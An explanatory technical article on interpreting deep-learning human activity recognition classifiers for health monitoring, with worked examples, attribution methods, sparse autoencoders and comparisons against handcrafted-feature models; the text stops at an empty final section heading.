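# Explaining deep-learning activity classifiers in health sensing: which input features drive their decisions

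## How activity classifiers turn sensor signals into labels

An activity classifier is a computer model that assigns a label to a stretch of data from a motion sensor, usually one in a phone, a watch or a small device strapped to the body. The label may name an activity, such as walking or sitting, or describe how a disease affects movement, such as "impaired gait". Researchers in this field, called human activity recognition, long built their classifiers on handcrafted features, which are quantities that people define in advance and compute from the signal, such as its variance. In the mid-2010s many turned to deep neural networks, which receive the sensor samples directly and learn from labelled examples what to compute. These networks output a label without indicating which parts of the signal led to it, and a separate line of research tries to identify those parts.

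Much of the interest in activity classifiers comes from medicine. Even simple activity monitoring is clinically useful, because low daily step counts are a risk factor for cardiovascular disease, stroke and dementia, among other conditions, according to research cited in *Open-Source, Step-Counting Algorithm for Smartphone Data Collected in Clinical and Nonclinical Settings*. Other classifiers detect impairment. Liu, Ramli and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Human Activity Recognition Using Wearable Sensors*, describe one that distinguishes children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic muscle disease, from their peers by how they walk with a phone at the lower back. Hammerla, Halloran and Plötz (2016), in *Deep, Convolutional, and Recurrent Models for Human Activity Recognition using Wearables*, trained networks to detect freezing of gait, in which a person with Parkinson's disease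 struggles to start walking. Researchers have also used networks to predict the risk of falls in older people and in people with multiple sclerosis (MS). Creagh, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for the Remote Characterisation of Ambulation in Multiple Sclerosis*, tried to distinguish people with MS from healthy volunteers using a two-minute walk, recorded outside the clinic with a phone in a running belt. The example below uses that study's data format.

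### What the sensors measure

A gyroscope measures angular velocity, the rate at which the device turns about each of its three axes. An accelerometer measures something slightly different from what its name suggests. Kok, Hol and Schön (2017), in *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation*, write the quantity, called specific force, as

f = R(a − g)

where a is the acceleration of the device, g is the gravity vector, which points down, and R rotates the result into the device's own axes. For a phone lying still on a table a is zero, so the sensor reads −g, that is, 1 g (about 9.81 m/s²) pointing up. In free fall a equals g and the sensor reads zero.

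The phone's orientation determines which axis measures that 1 g. When the phone is upright, its vertical axis measures all of it. If the phone tilts by 30 degrees, that axis drops to 0.87 g and another rises to 0.5 g, even though the wearer's activity hasn't changed. The magnitude of the three readings, √(x² + y² + z²), stays at 1 g in both positions, so researchers often add it as a fourth channel (a channel is any one recorded or derived signal). Liu and colleagues could not guarantee that the sensors on their intensive-care patients would all face the same way, so they had to look for features that did not depend on orientation.

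The readings also contain noise and a slowly drifting bias. When Kok and colleagues left a phone still on a table, the readings on its two horizontal axes did not average zero, and they could not tell whether the sensor was biased or the table slightly sloped. When they integrated the readings to estimate the phone's position, the result drifted by several metres in ten seconds. This drift is a good reason to classify activities from the pattern of acceleration rather than from the body's estimated path.

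### Cutting a recording into windows

At 50 samples a second, a two-minute walk gives 6,000 samples per channel. Before classifying a recording, researchers cut it into short windows that each receive one label. *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), a public dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, uses a common format. It contains recordings of 30 volunteers who performed six activities with a phone at the waist. Each window has 128 samples, or 2.56 seconds, and overlaps the next by half. Creagh and colleagues used the same length and overlap with four channels (three axes and the magnitude), so each window is a grid of 4 × 128 = 512 numbers. Their 970 walking tests yielded 82,450 windows, about 85 per test.

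The right window length depends on the movement. A window that is too short may not hold enough of the activity to recognise it, and one that is too long may contain several activities. Hammerla and colleagues used one-second windows for freezing of gait and 5.12-second windows for a mix of household and sporting activities. Labels do not always match what happens in a window. In the intensive-care project of Liu and colleagues, an expert labelled each minute of data, but repositioning a patient took less than 20 seconds. As a result, many windows were labelled with an activity that was not happening in them.

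Window labels must also be combined to classify a person. Creagh and colleagues classified each window, took a majority vote over the windows in each walk, and then took a second vote over each participant's walks. An explanation of one window therefore covers only one of the votes behind a participant's label.

### From window to handcrafted features

Suppose a phone is upright at someone's waist, and its vertical channel reads 1 g plus a 2 Hz sine wave with an amplitude of 0.3 g. The horizontal channels stay at zero, so the magnitude channel equals the vertical one. These numbers are invented, and real steps are sharper and less regular.

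The mean over the window is about 1 g, which is gravity. The standard deviation is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21 g, and measures how vigorous the movement is. A Fourier transform rewrites the signal as a sum of sine waves, and the frequency of the strongest wave is the dominant frequency. Here that is 2 Hz, which at one peak per step means 120 steps a minute. However, a plain transform of a 2.56-second window only has entries every 1/2.56, or about 0.39 Hz. The entry nearest 2 Hz is at 1.95 Hz, so the computed feature would be 1.95 Hz, or 117 steps a minute.

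Real systems compute many more such features. The UCI dataset supplies 561 per window, and its makers first separated gravity from body movement with a filter that passes only frequencies below 0.3 Hz. In the example, this filter would separate the constant 1 g from the 2 Hz sine. A conventional classifier then learns to map the features to labels. Creagh and colleagues compared the network with a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the classes in the space of features.

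With few enough features, the classifier can be a short rule. Straczkiewicz, Huang and Onnela (2023), in *A “one-size-fits-most” walking recognition method for smartphones, smartwatches, and wearable accelerometers*, label phone data as walking if the signal swings by at least 0.3 g from trough to peak and repeats 1.4 to 2.3 times a second, without strong components at other frequencies, and if this lasts at least three seconds. The invented window passes on amplitude (0.6 g) and frequency, but at 2.56 seconds it is too short to count. Across 20 datasets with 1,240 people, the method found between 92% and 97% of normal walking, depending on the sensor's position on the body. With the sensor at the waist, it found only 2% of treadmill walking at one mile an hour. The likely reason is the very slow gait. Readers can see from the rule why that would matter, and that patients who walk slowly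 are at risk of the same error.

### From window to class score in a convolutional network

A raw-signal network takes the 512 numbers themselves as input, usually after some cleaning, which limits what the network can use. Creagh and colleagues rescaled their signals to zero mean and unit variance. In the example, this rescaling would remove the constant 1 g, so an explanation claiming that such a network relied on it would be wrong.

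Most of these networks are convolutional. A convolution slides a short filter, a list of weights, along the signal. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for time series classification*, give the operation at time t as

C_t = f(ω · X_(t−l/2 : t+l/2) + b)

At each position t, the network multiplies the l weights of the filter ω by the l samples around t, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function f. A filter with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 computes a moving average, and one with weights −1, 0, 1 computes how much the signal has risen across three samples. The invented vertical channel begins 1.000, 1.075, 1.145, so with no bias the second filter's first result is 0.145. The 1 g of gravity cancels, and the difference is positive while the acceleration rises and negative while it falls.

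The usual choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU applied, the rising filter outputs a burst of positive values for each step and zeros in between, so it acts as a crude step detector.

A filter normally spans all channels. With four channels, a filter three samples wide has 3 × 4 = 12 weights and a bias, and the network applies the same 13 numbers at every position. A single unit connected to the whole window would need 513. *Bake off redux* (2023), a review of time series classification, counts this weight sharing as a significant advantage. Each layer has many filters (16 to 128 in Hammerla and colleagues' experiments), and each filter produces its own output sequence, called a feature map.

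The next step is pooling. Hammerla and colleagues kept the larger of each pair of neighbouring values, which halves the length of the map and makes the exact moment of a step matter less. Sliding a three-sample filter along 128 samples gives 126 values, and pooling reduces these to 63. A second layer of filters then works on the pooled maps. If these filters are also three values wide, each of their outputs depends on 8 of the original samples, or 0.16 seconds, and outputs from later layers depend on longer stretches of the signal.

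Finally, one or more fully connected layers combine everything into a class score for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scores are 2.0 for walking, 1.0 for stairs and 0.5 for standing. The probabilities are then 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and the label is walking. The probability of walking also depends on the other scores. If the stairs score fell to zero, the probability of walking would rise to 0.74 even though its own score stayed the same. An explanation of the probability can therefore differ from an explanation of the score, because evidence against stairs can raise the probability of walking without changing its score.

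The network learns its filter weights during training, starting from random values. For each training window, it computes its probabilities, and a loss function measures the error, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label (0.46 in the example, if the person was walking). Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the loss, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many repetitions the filters are useful for the task, but they have no names, and few are as easy to describe as the filter −1, 0, 1.

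### What it means to explain a decision

People want to know what drove a classifier's decision for different reasons. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, a review of the field by Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes developers who want to diagnose errors and find spurious correlations, and clinicians who want to check the model's behaviour against what they know. Liu and colleagues report that medical practitioners in the Duchenne project wanted both an accurate result and an interpretation of it.

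The most common kind of answer is an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to one output of the model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it formally. Let F be the model, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input, and x′ a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. The attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to x′. For the example window, n is 512, so the attribution has one score for every sample in every channel.

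Some attribution methods include a baseline because crediting a cause means comparing with a case where the cause is absent. For pictures, the suggested baseline is a black image. The choice is less obvious for an accelerometer, because all zeros in the raw signal would mean the phone is in free fall, whereas a phone at rest reads a steady 1 g. If the mean has already been subtracted, zeros represent the average reading.

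Suppose a linear model computes a walking score as 10 times the standard deviation plus 0.5 times the dominant frequency (invented weights). The example window scores 2.1 + 1.0 = 3.1. With a motionless phone as the baseline, where both features are zero, the attributions are 2.1 for the standard deviation and 1.0 for the frequency. In a non-linear model, the definition alone does not determine the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both. For the inputs 1 and 3, their own method gives all the credit to the first input, while a method from the economics of cost sharing splits it equally. They concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

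An attribution of this kind is a local explanation, which means it explains one prediction. In one window from a healthy participant, Creagh and colleagues found high relevance at the steps, in the vertical and magnitude channels. Finding out whether the network does the same for other people requires a global explanation, which describes the model's overall behaviour and is also needed for choosing sensors or looking for bias. Creagh and colleagues moved some way towards this by building an average window for each group and computing relevance for that. But they averaged only windows that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 0.85, so the result doesn't explain its mistakes or its less confident predictions.

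Explaining a disease takes a further step. In windows from people with moderate MS, the relevance fell on steps and the high-frequency disturbances that came with them. Creagh and colleagues suggest a link with gait variability, a known sign of MS. Their earlier work gives this some support, since its handcrafted features had pointed to similar properties of the signal. However, they say that they judged the relevance maps only by eye and could not observe the walks. The groups also differed in sex, as 18 of the 24 healthy participants were men, compared with 16 of the 52 with mild MS. A network could separate these groups partly by how men and women walk, and even a perfectly accurate explanation of that network would then partly explain sex differences in gait.

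## Why a network trained on raw signals is hard to explain

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can inspect all its filter weights and repeat the calculation from signal window to class score. This explains little about the network's decisions, because most of the intermediate values don't correspond to anything people have a name for, and the acceleration signal itself is hard to interpret.

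### Filters that work on other filters

A first-layer filter such as −1, 0, 1 is easy to inspect, because its weights apply directly to acceleration. Later filters take feature maps as their input. The stretch of original signal that can affect one value in the network is that value's receptive field, and its length follows a simple rule. If neighbouring values in a map are j samples apart, a filter of width k adds (k − 1) × j samples. Pooling by 2 adds j samples and then doubles j. For three convolutions of width 5, with pooling after the first and second, this gives:

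| Step | Spacing of its inputs (samples) | Samples added | Receptive field (samples) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Pooling 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolution 2 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Convolution 3 | 4 | 16 | 32 |

At 50 Hz, 32 samples last 0.64 seconds. Someone walking at 120 steps a minute takes a step every 0.5 seconds, so a third-layer unit responds to roughly one step. The time that a given number of samples covers depends on the sampling rate. *Variable Input Masked Autoencoders for Wrist-Worn Accelerometry* (2026) points out that 0.2 seconds is 10 samples at 50 Hz but only two at 10 Hz.

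If the layers only multiplied and added, the three filters would be equivalent to a single filter with 32 weights per channel, which one could plot and perhaps recognise. ReLU and pooling prevent this because which values they let through differs from window to window, so the unit has no fixed set of weights on the acceleration signal. The unit also combines many maps. With 16 filters per layer, a third-layer filter has 5 × 16 = 80 weights, each applied to a map that already mixes 16 others. A unit could respond both to a hard footfall and to a phone bumping in a pocket, and training would not separate the two unless doing so reduced the error. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem in language models, where single units tend to encode many concepts at once.

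### Samples that mean little on their own

When an attribution highlights part of a photograph, the reader can usually see that it is an ear or a wheel. A highlighted sensor reading is harder to identify. A vertical reading of 0.87 g could come from a motionless phone tilted by 30 degrees or from the invented walking window in the previous section, which has that value twice in every cycle. Kundu and colleagues call this a semantic gap between sensor measurements and human actions, and *MoPFormer* (2025) also notes that motion-sensor data is less intuitive to people than video.

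Longer stretches of signal are easier to interpret, but often only for a specialist. *FoGConcept* (Chi, Clapham and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that detects freezing of gait from sensors on both ankles. In its example of shuffling, the gyroscopes register the feet rotating in turn, as they would in walking, while the acceleration stays weak and irregular. To recognise shuffling, a reader has to know what it is and compare the two kinds of signal.

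### The same walk an eighth of a second later

If the invented window, with its 2 Hz sine wave, started 0.125 seconds (a quarter of a cycle) later, the vertical channel would begin at 1.3 g instead of 1.0 g. The mean, standard deviation and dominant frequency would barely change, but nearly every sample would. Compared sample by sample, the original window would be closer to one from a motionless upright phone, at a constant 1 g, than to the shifted window of the same walk. The root-mean-square difference is 0.21 g for the motionless phone and about 0.3 g for the shifted walk.

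Convolution solves part of this problem. When a step comes earlier or later, the burst it produces in a feature map shifts with it, and pooling mostly removes shifts of about one sample. A fully connected layer, however, has separate weights for each position in the map, so it has to learn to produce the same output wherever the steps occur.

A person reading an explanation can't interpret a sample's position the same way in every window. Samples 30 to 40 may contain a footfall in one window and the gap between two footfalls in the next, so averaging relevance scores over many windows blurs them unless researchers first align the steps.

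### Evidence that no single moment contains

Two windows with the same amplitude contain the same range of values, even if one swings once a second and the other twice. Only the spacing of the peaks distinguishes them. Regularity shows only over a longer stretch of signal, because it depends on several gaps between peaks. Suppose four successive gaps are all 25 samples long for one walker, but 21, 29, 23 and 27 for another (invented numbers). The average pace is identical and each step may look normal, but the second walk is uneven. A receptive field of 32 samples has room for two of these peaks, and so for one gap. Only the later, fully connected layers can compare several gaps.

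An attribution over samples might highlight the peaks in both windows, but the reader would have to guess whether their height, rate or evenness mattered. Some methods assign relevance to frequencies instead, which helps show whether rate mattered.

Chi and colleagues found some evidence that different parts of a network respond to movements of different durations. Their detector processes windows of 1.28, 2.56 and 5.12 seconds in parallel. Internal features they linked to single foot strikes were active most often in the shortest window, and a feature they linked to rhythmic walking was active most often in the longest.

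### Different inputs, same decision

In the invented window, the magnitude channel repeats the vertical one exactly. One network could use only the vertical channel, another only the magnitude, and a third the average of the two. All three could give identical outputs, yet the correct explanation would be different for each. Neighbouring samples are nearly as redundant, since in this sine wave the average of two neighbours gives the sample between them to within 0.01 g.

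Real recordings show similar redundancy. Khaertdinov and Asteriadis (2023), in *Explaining, Analyzing, and Probing Representations of Self-Supervised Learning Models*, trained networks on the UCI smartphone recordings and measured their F1 score, which combines the share of each activity that a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct. With all channels, a network trained on labelled data scored 91.2 out of 100. When they replaced the gyroscope signals with random noise in both training and testing, it still scored 89.7. Without the accelerometer, the score fell to 64.4. A network can apparently classify these six activities almost as well with the accelerometer alone, so it is hard to infer from a particular network's accuracy whether it also uses the gyroscope.

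They also compared this kind of training with SimCLR, a method that first learns from unlabelled recordings. On MobiAct, another phone dataset, the two networks scored similarly, at 83.3 and 81.2. But when one randomly chosen channel contained noise during testing only, the share of standing windows that the first network recognised fell by 53 percentage points, against 9 for the SimCLR network. The two must have been using their inputs differently. Redundancy also complicates tests that remove a channel, since a correlated channel can make up for the missing one.

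### Pictures of feature maps and embeddings

An early attempt to look inside an activity classifier also used the UCI recordings. In *Understanding and Improving Deep Neural Network for Activity Recognition*, Li, Si and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on nine channels: total acceleration, body acceleration with gravity removed, and rotation, each along three axes. Each filter covered five samples of one channel at a time, so each column of a feature map still belonged to one sensor channel. The researchers drew the maps as images for six randomly chosen windows of each activity and noted which columns stood out.

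For sitting, the maps highlighted total acceleration along the phone's x-axis, where Li and colleagues expected gravity to act. They checked the maps by setting one channel at a time to zero. Without this channel, the network recognised only 9% of sitting windows, while without any other single channel it recognised at least 83%. The maps matched this test less well for walking downstairs. They highlighted both body acceleration and total acceleration along the x-axis, but the network classified 4% of windows correctly without body acceleration and 95% without total acceleration. Li and colleagues considered the two sets of results essentially consistent. The network may not have needed both channels, since they differ mainly by gravity, or the maps may have been misleading.

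Even where the check succeeded, a bright column identified a channel but did not show whether the network was responding to the movement's size, speed or rhythm. *Preliminary Investigation of Visualizing Human Activity Recognition Neural Network* (Hara, Yoshimura and Maekawa, 2019) proposed generating acceleration signals to visualise a network. This goes beyond naming a channel, though someone must still interpret the signal.

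Aquino, Costa and Costa Filho (2023), in *Explaining and Visualizing Embeddings of One-Dimensional Convolutional Models in Human Activity Recognition*, studied how a network arranges whole windows. They trained it on three-second windows from an accelerometer worn at the waist. The network had four blocks of two convolutional layers each, with filters eight samples wide. If pooling follows each block, the rule above gives a receptive field of 106 samples after the third block and more than the whole 151-sample window in the fourth. They took each window's embedding, the list of numbers the network computes for it, from the layer just before the classification.

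To plot these embeddings they used t-SNE, a method that places points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. It first computes p_ij, a probability that expresses how close points i and j are in the original space, and q_ij, the equivalent on the plane. It then moves the points to minimise

C = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

A pair that is close in the original space but far apart on the plane adds heavily to this cost.

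When Aquino and colleagues applied t-SNE to the raw samples, the activities overlapped, as expected if shifting a walk changes its samples so much. When they applied it to the embeddings, most activities formed separate groups, consistent with the network's 98% accuracy on three men it had not trained on. The plot also showed, as the accuracy could not, that sitting had split into three clusters, one for each man, so the embeddings contained information about who was sitting as well as what he was doing.

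The method is useful for finding such subgroups and spotting unusual windows. For example, one window labelled as walking downstairs appeared among the jogging windows, but the plot did not show whether the network or the label was wrong. The axes of a t-SNE plot do not correspond to any property of the signal. The plot shows which windows the network places close together, and a person has to work out what they have in common.

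The arrangement may also hold for only one dataset. When Aquino and colleagues passed a second dataset through the same network, the activities were more mixed than in the raw data. A network trained on the second dataset did separate activities in the first. The researchers suggest that differences in people, sensors or the phone's position on the belt could explain why the first network failed.

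### Probing for named properties

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a specific property from the internal values of a frozen network. Khaertdinov and Asteriadis probed for the wearer's identity. On the UCI recordings, the probe's F1 score was 6.9 for the network trained with labels and 48.7 for the SimCLR network, although the two networks recognised activities about equally well. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the classifier uses it.

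To explain decisions, it would be more useful to probe for properties such as step frequency or evenness. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) does this for brain recordings, testing each layer of several networks for a list of handcrafted features. There seems to be no such study of movement models. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026) uses linear probes on a movement model, but to predict traits such as age, smoking and self-rated health.

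In a related technique, described in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), researchers collect examples that show a concept and others that do not, then train a linear classifier to separate the network's internal values for the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. For gait, this would require windows that someone had already labelled as, say, shuffling.

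### Finding features without naming them first

Other methods look for structure first and name it afterwards. In *Foundation models for movement data*, Bräuer, Cauchi and Strodthoff (2026) clustered the internal values of four accelerometer models that had been pretrained on large datasets and then adapted to particular tasks. Running and jumping each activated a few distinct clusters. Sitting, standing and lying shared many clusters, and climbing overlapped with walking. The labels may partly explain the overlap, since videos of the climbing sessions also show turns and standing. Bräuer and colleagues have not yet named the clusters or compared them with the videos.

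A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal values from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified. When the concept is already known, simpler methods such as logistic regression have often done better.

Chi and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to their freezing detector, which is a transformer, a type of network that relates all the time steps in a window to one another, and not a convolutional network. They believe theirs is the first such analysis of freezing of gait with wearable sensors. At each time step the detector has 128 internal values, h, which the autoencoder approximates as

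h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₂₀₄₈d₂₀₄₈

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction learned in training, and each z is the strength of one feature. At most 32 of the strengths are above zero. When Chi and colleagues substituted the approximation for h, the predicted probability of freezing changed by only 0.0013 on average.

They then pushed h along one feature's direction at a time, wherever that feature was active, and recomputed the probability of freezing. The probability changed by at least 0.10 for 38 features. They inspected the windows in which each of these was most active and found a consistent movement for nine, including the start of walking, pivot turns, shuffling and trembling in place. Strengthening the shuffling and trembling features raised the probability, while strengthening the features for starting to walk and pivot turns lowered it. Eight of the nine features had a larger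 effect than any of 1,000 random directions. Three experts independently described the windows, and at least two agreed on the movement for eight of the nine features.

This is probably the most direct evidence so far that features inside a movement model can match movements that clinicians recognise. The same nine features also appeared when Chi and colleagues repeated the procedure on a second dataset. However, 29 of the 38 influential features still have no name. In the second dataset, 96 features passed the 0.10 threshold, but only 45 had a larger effect than 95% of random directions. Doubling the number of layers made the two foot-strike features disappear. Chi and colleagues checked their descriptions on 13 participants set aside for this, but the detector and the autoencoder had both trained on all 23. The researchers also had no reliable way to turn the altered internal values back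 into a sensor signal, so they could not show what change in a person's walking would have the same effect.

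## Choosing between handcrafted features and a raw-signal network

A developer can avoid these difficulties by classifying windows from handcrafted features instead of using a raw-signal network. An explanation can then refer to quantities with known definitions, such as the standard deviation or the dominant frequency. This helps less if the resulting classifier is hard to understand, and the classifier may be less accurate than a raw-signal network.

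### Reading a classifier with 192 features

A classifier with two or three features can be as easy to follow as the walking rule of Straczkiewicz and colleagues, but most use many more. In *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization*, Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2022) computed 192 features per window with the TSFEL software library. One of their classifiers was a logistic regression, which scores each activity by a weighted sum of the features and so has 960 weights for five activities. Each weight belongs to a named feature, but 960 weights are too many for a reader to take in at once.

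Correlated features make the weights harder to interpret. In the invented walking window, the magnitude channel repeats the vertical one, so both have a standard deviation of 0.21 g. If a walking score gives the vertical standard deviation a weight of 10 and the magnitude's a weight of 0, the score is 2.1. Weights of 5 and 5 would give the same score, and so would 20 and −10. Someone who read the −10 on its own would conclude that a more variable magnitude counts against walking, although the score rises with movement. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which would favour 5 and 5 here. The even split would come from the penalty and would not show that both channels matter equally.

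*An Empirical Evaluation of Time-Series Feature Sets* (2021) compared seven feature libraries and found so much redundancy in TSFEL that components numbering less than a tenth of its features could capture most of the variation. Some of this redundancy came from individual Fourier coefficients, which Bento and colleagues left out, so their 192 features probably overlap less. The least redundant library was catch22, whose designers chose 22 features to overlap as little as possible. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) notes that a set of 783 features describes a signal more fully than one of 22, but could be more prone to overfitting when there are few training samples.

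### Assumptions built into the features

Conventional pedometer algorithms assume that people walk regularly. In research cited in *Temporal Step Supervision for Robust Step Counting from Wearable Accelerometers*, their errors were 3–8% for regular walking and 11–466% for irregular walking. At an error of 466%, an algorithm counts more than five steps for each one the person takes. Irregular walking is common in the diseases that clinicians want to monitor, so these algorithms are least accurate for many of the patients who need monitoring.

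Designers can also overlook a useful property. The two invented walkers in the previous section, one even and one uneven, could have the same mean and standard deviation of acceleration and the same average pace. A designer who thought of unevenness could add the standard deviation of the gaps between steps, which is zero for the even walker and about 3.2 samples (0.06 seconds at 50 Hz) for the uneven one. A network trained on enough examples of both kinds of walking could learn to separate them without anyone specifying this feature. The developer would then have to find out whether the network was using unevenness or something else.

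### A comparison on five datasets

Bento and colleagues compared how well the two approaches handle test data that differ from the training data. They combined five public datasets with 63 participants, who wore accelerometers at positions from the ankle to the head. They converted all recordings to 50 Hz, added the magnitude as a fourth channel and reduced the labels to walking, running, sitting, standing and stairs. The combined dataset had 43,511 five-second windows.

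They fed the 192 features either to logistic regression or to a small neural network with one hidden layer. For comparison, they trained three convolutional networks on the signal itself, including a "base" CNN and a deeper ResNet, whose connections can skip layers. They tested every model in four settings:

- **Random split:** they set aside 30% of the windows in each dataset at random, so the same people could appear in training and testing.
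- **New people:** they set aside about 30% of the people in each dataset.
- **New dataset, four sources:** they trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth.
- **New dataset, one source:** they trained on one dataset and tested on another.

To check that these settings were increasingly difficult, they divided the distance between training and test data by the distance between two samples of the training data. Measured on the handcrafted features, this ratio was 1.02 for the random split and then 1.42, 2.27 and 3.31. The average F1 scores, in per cent, were:

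| Model | Random split | New people | New dataset, four sources | New dataset, one source | Average without random split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base CNN | 92.10 | 80.79 | 66.94 | 48.30 | 65.34 |
| ResNet | 92.46 | 81.16 | 67.22 | 46.57 | 64.98 |
| Features, logistic regression | 90.54 | 87.08 | 71.94 | 50.97 | 70.00 |
| Features, small neural network | 92.87 | 87.09 | 70.11 | 51.45 | 69.55 |
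| Base CNN with features added | 93.48 | 85.28 | 67.74 | 47.84 | 66.95 |

The base CNN beat logistic regression by 1.6 points on the random split, but logistic regression was ahead by 4.7 points over the three shifted settings. The CNN's lead on the random split was probably due more to the classifier than to the features, because the same 192 features scored 92.87 with the small neural network, higher than any of the purely convolutional models.

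The advantage of handcrafted features over the base CNN was largest for new people, at 6.3 points. With a single training dataset, it was only 2.7 points, less than the typical variation between datasets, and neither model's score would be good enough for clinical use. Every model gained roughly 20 points when it trained on four datasets instead of one, about four times the average difference between logistic regression and the CNN.

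Bento and colleagues suggest that handcrafted features are more stable because people define them in advance from knowledge that should hold across datasets, whereas a network may learn correlations specific to its training data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not examine what their networks relied on. They also found that the CNN's scores varied more with training settings such as the learning rate. A developer who picks the network that does best on familiar data may therefore find that it does worse than expected on other data.

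### Adding features to a network

The last row of the table shows a hybrid model. Bento and colleagues joined the 192 features to the CNN's internal values near the end of the network, and an extra layer combined the two before classification. Averaged over the shifted settings, the hybrid closed about a third of the gap between the CNN and logistic regression. Nearly all of the gain was on new people, where the score rose by 4.5 points. On new datasets, it rose by 0.8 points with four sources and fell by 0.5 with one.

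A hybrid model is also hard to explain. An attribution method can divide credit between the handcrafted and learned features, but the two sets may measure some of the same things, so the division can be as arbitrary as the one between the vertical and magnitude channels. Any learned features that receive credit still have to be explained themselves.

Better training can help a raw-signal network about as much as turning it into a hybrid. In a follow-up, *Exploring Regularization Methods for Domain Generalization in Accelerometer-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2023) tried several techniques against overfitting. One of the best was Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two windows and their labels. It raised the ResNet's average over the shifted settings from 64.98 to 66.48, close to the 66.77 of a ResNet hybrid but still below the 70.00 of logistic regression.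 With four source datasets, however, the ResNet with Mixup reached 71.18, close to logistic regression's 71.94. At least some of the networks' disadvantage therefore came from how the researchers had trained them.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability?

In the 2022 results, the model with named inputs and the simplest classifier did best under shift. This is evidence against the common assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate.

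However, Bento and colleagues measured only accuracy. They did not test any explanations or ask anyone to interpret a model. Their results show that a developer can use named features without necessarily losing accuracy, but not that people can understand a classifier with 960 weights. The small neural network that used the same features had about 25,000 weights, and explaining its decisions would require an attribution method, as it would for a CNN.

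Named inputs would still make that attribution easier to read. For one of these windows, an attribution over the raw signal has 1,000 scores, one for each of 250 samples in four channels. An attribution over the features has 192, and it can separate the size of a movement from its rate, which highlighted samples often cannot do. Correlations between features would still make it hard to tell which of them should get the credit. A model that people can follow from input to output, such as a short rule, is clearest, and neither feature-based model in this experiment is nearly that easy to follow.

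### Pretraining on 700,000 days of movement

Labelled movement data are scarce because someone usually has to watch video of the participants and annotate it. Unlabelled data are much easier to collect. In *Self-supervised learning for human activity recognition*, Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2024) used recordings from UK Biobank, a British health study in which more than 100,000 people wore a wrist accelerometer for a week.

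The researchers altered some ten-second windows by reversing them, cutting them into four pieces and shuffling the pieces, or stretching and compressing parts of them in time. The network learned to detect each kind of alteration, which requires no activity labels. A motionless window looks much the same after any of these alterations, so the researchers sampled windows with more movement more often. Without this step, the network did no better than chance at detecting reversed windows.

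They then fine-tuned the network on eight smaller datasets by continuing its training with activity labels. For each dataset, they tested it on people whose data was not used in training. They compared it with the same network without pretraining and with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that used handcrafted features, including the mean, standard deviation and range of each axis and the two strongest frequencies.

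Without pretraining, the network did worse than the random forest on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was Capture-24, the largest, with about 150 people. On ADL, which has seven people and about 600 windows, the network's F1 score was 41.4 out of 100 and the random forest's was 76.4. Pretraining raised the network's score to 82.9. The pretrained network beat the random forest on all eight datasets, by between 3 and 18 points, with a median of about 8. (The abstract's median improvement of 24.4% is relative to the network without pretraining, which was usually the weaker competitor.)

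This is good evidence that learned features can now outperform a conventional set of handcrafted ones, even with few labels. But the advantage depended on fine-tuning the whole network. When Yuan and colleagues retrained only its final layers, the random forest still performed better on two of the small datasets. They also fine-tuned the pretrained network on labelled data from each dataset before testing it there. The experiment therefore resembles Bento and colleagues' test on new people, and it does not show how well the network would perform at a new site with no labelled data.

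### What the pretrained network responded to

In an earlier preprint of the same study, Yuan and colleagues (2022) describe in more detail how they examined the network using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the layers to the input samples. They filmed a participant who wore an accelerometer while shaking hands and playing tennis, so that they could compare the relevance scores with the video.

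During tennis, relevance tended to be high when the player swung at and hit the ball. In altered windows, it tended to be high at unnatural breaks in the rhythm and at mismatches between axes. It was low when the person was motionless. The researchers also tested several attribution methods on data from 1,000 people by replacing samples with noise, starting with the most relevant. For most methods, accuracy fell faster than when they replaced samples at random, so the scores identified parts of the signal that the network used.

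But the network used them to decide whether someone had altered the window. The analysis does not explain why a fine-tuned version, with different weights, labels a window as walking. The network was also wrong about some of the examples. It gave a 68% probability that the pieces of the unaltered hand-shaking recording had been shuffled. An attribution can highlight a recognisable movement even when the output it explains is incorrect.

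### Pretrained models against smaller networks

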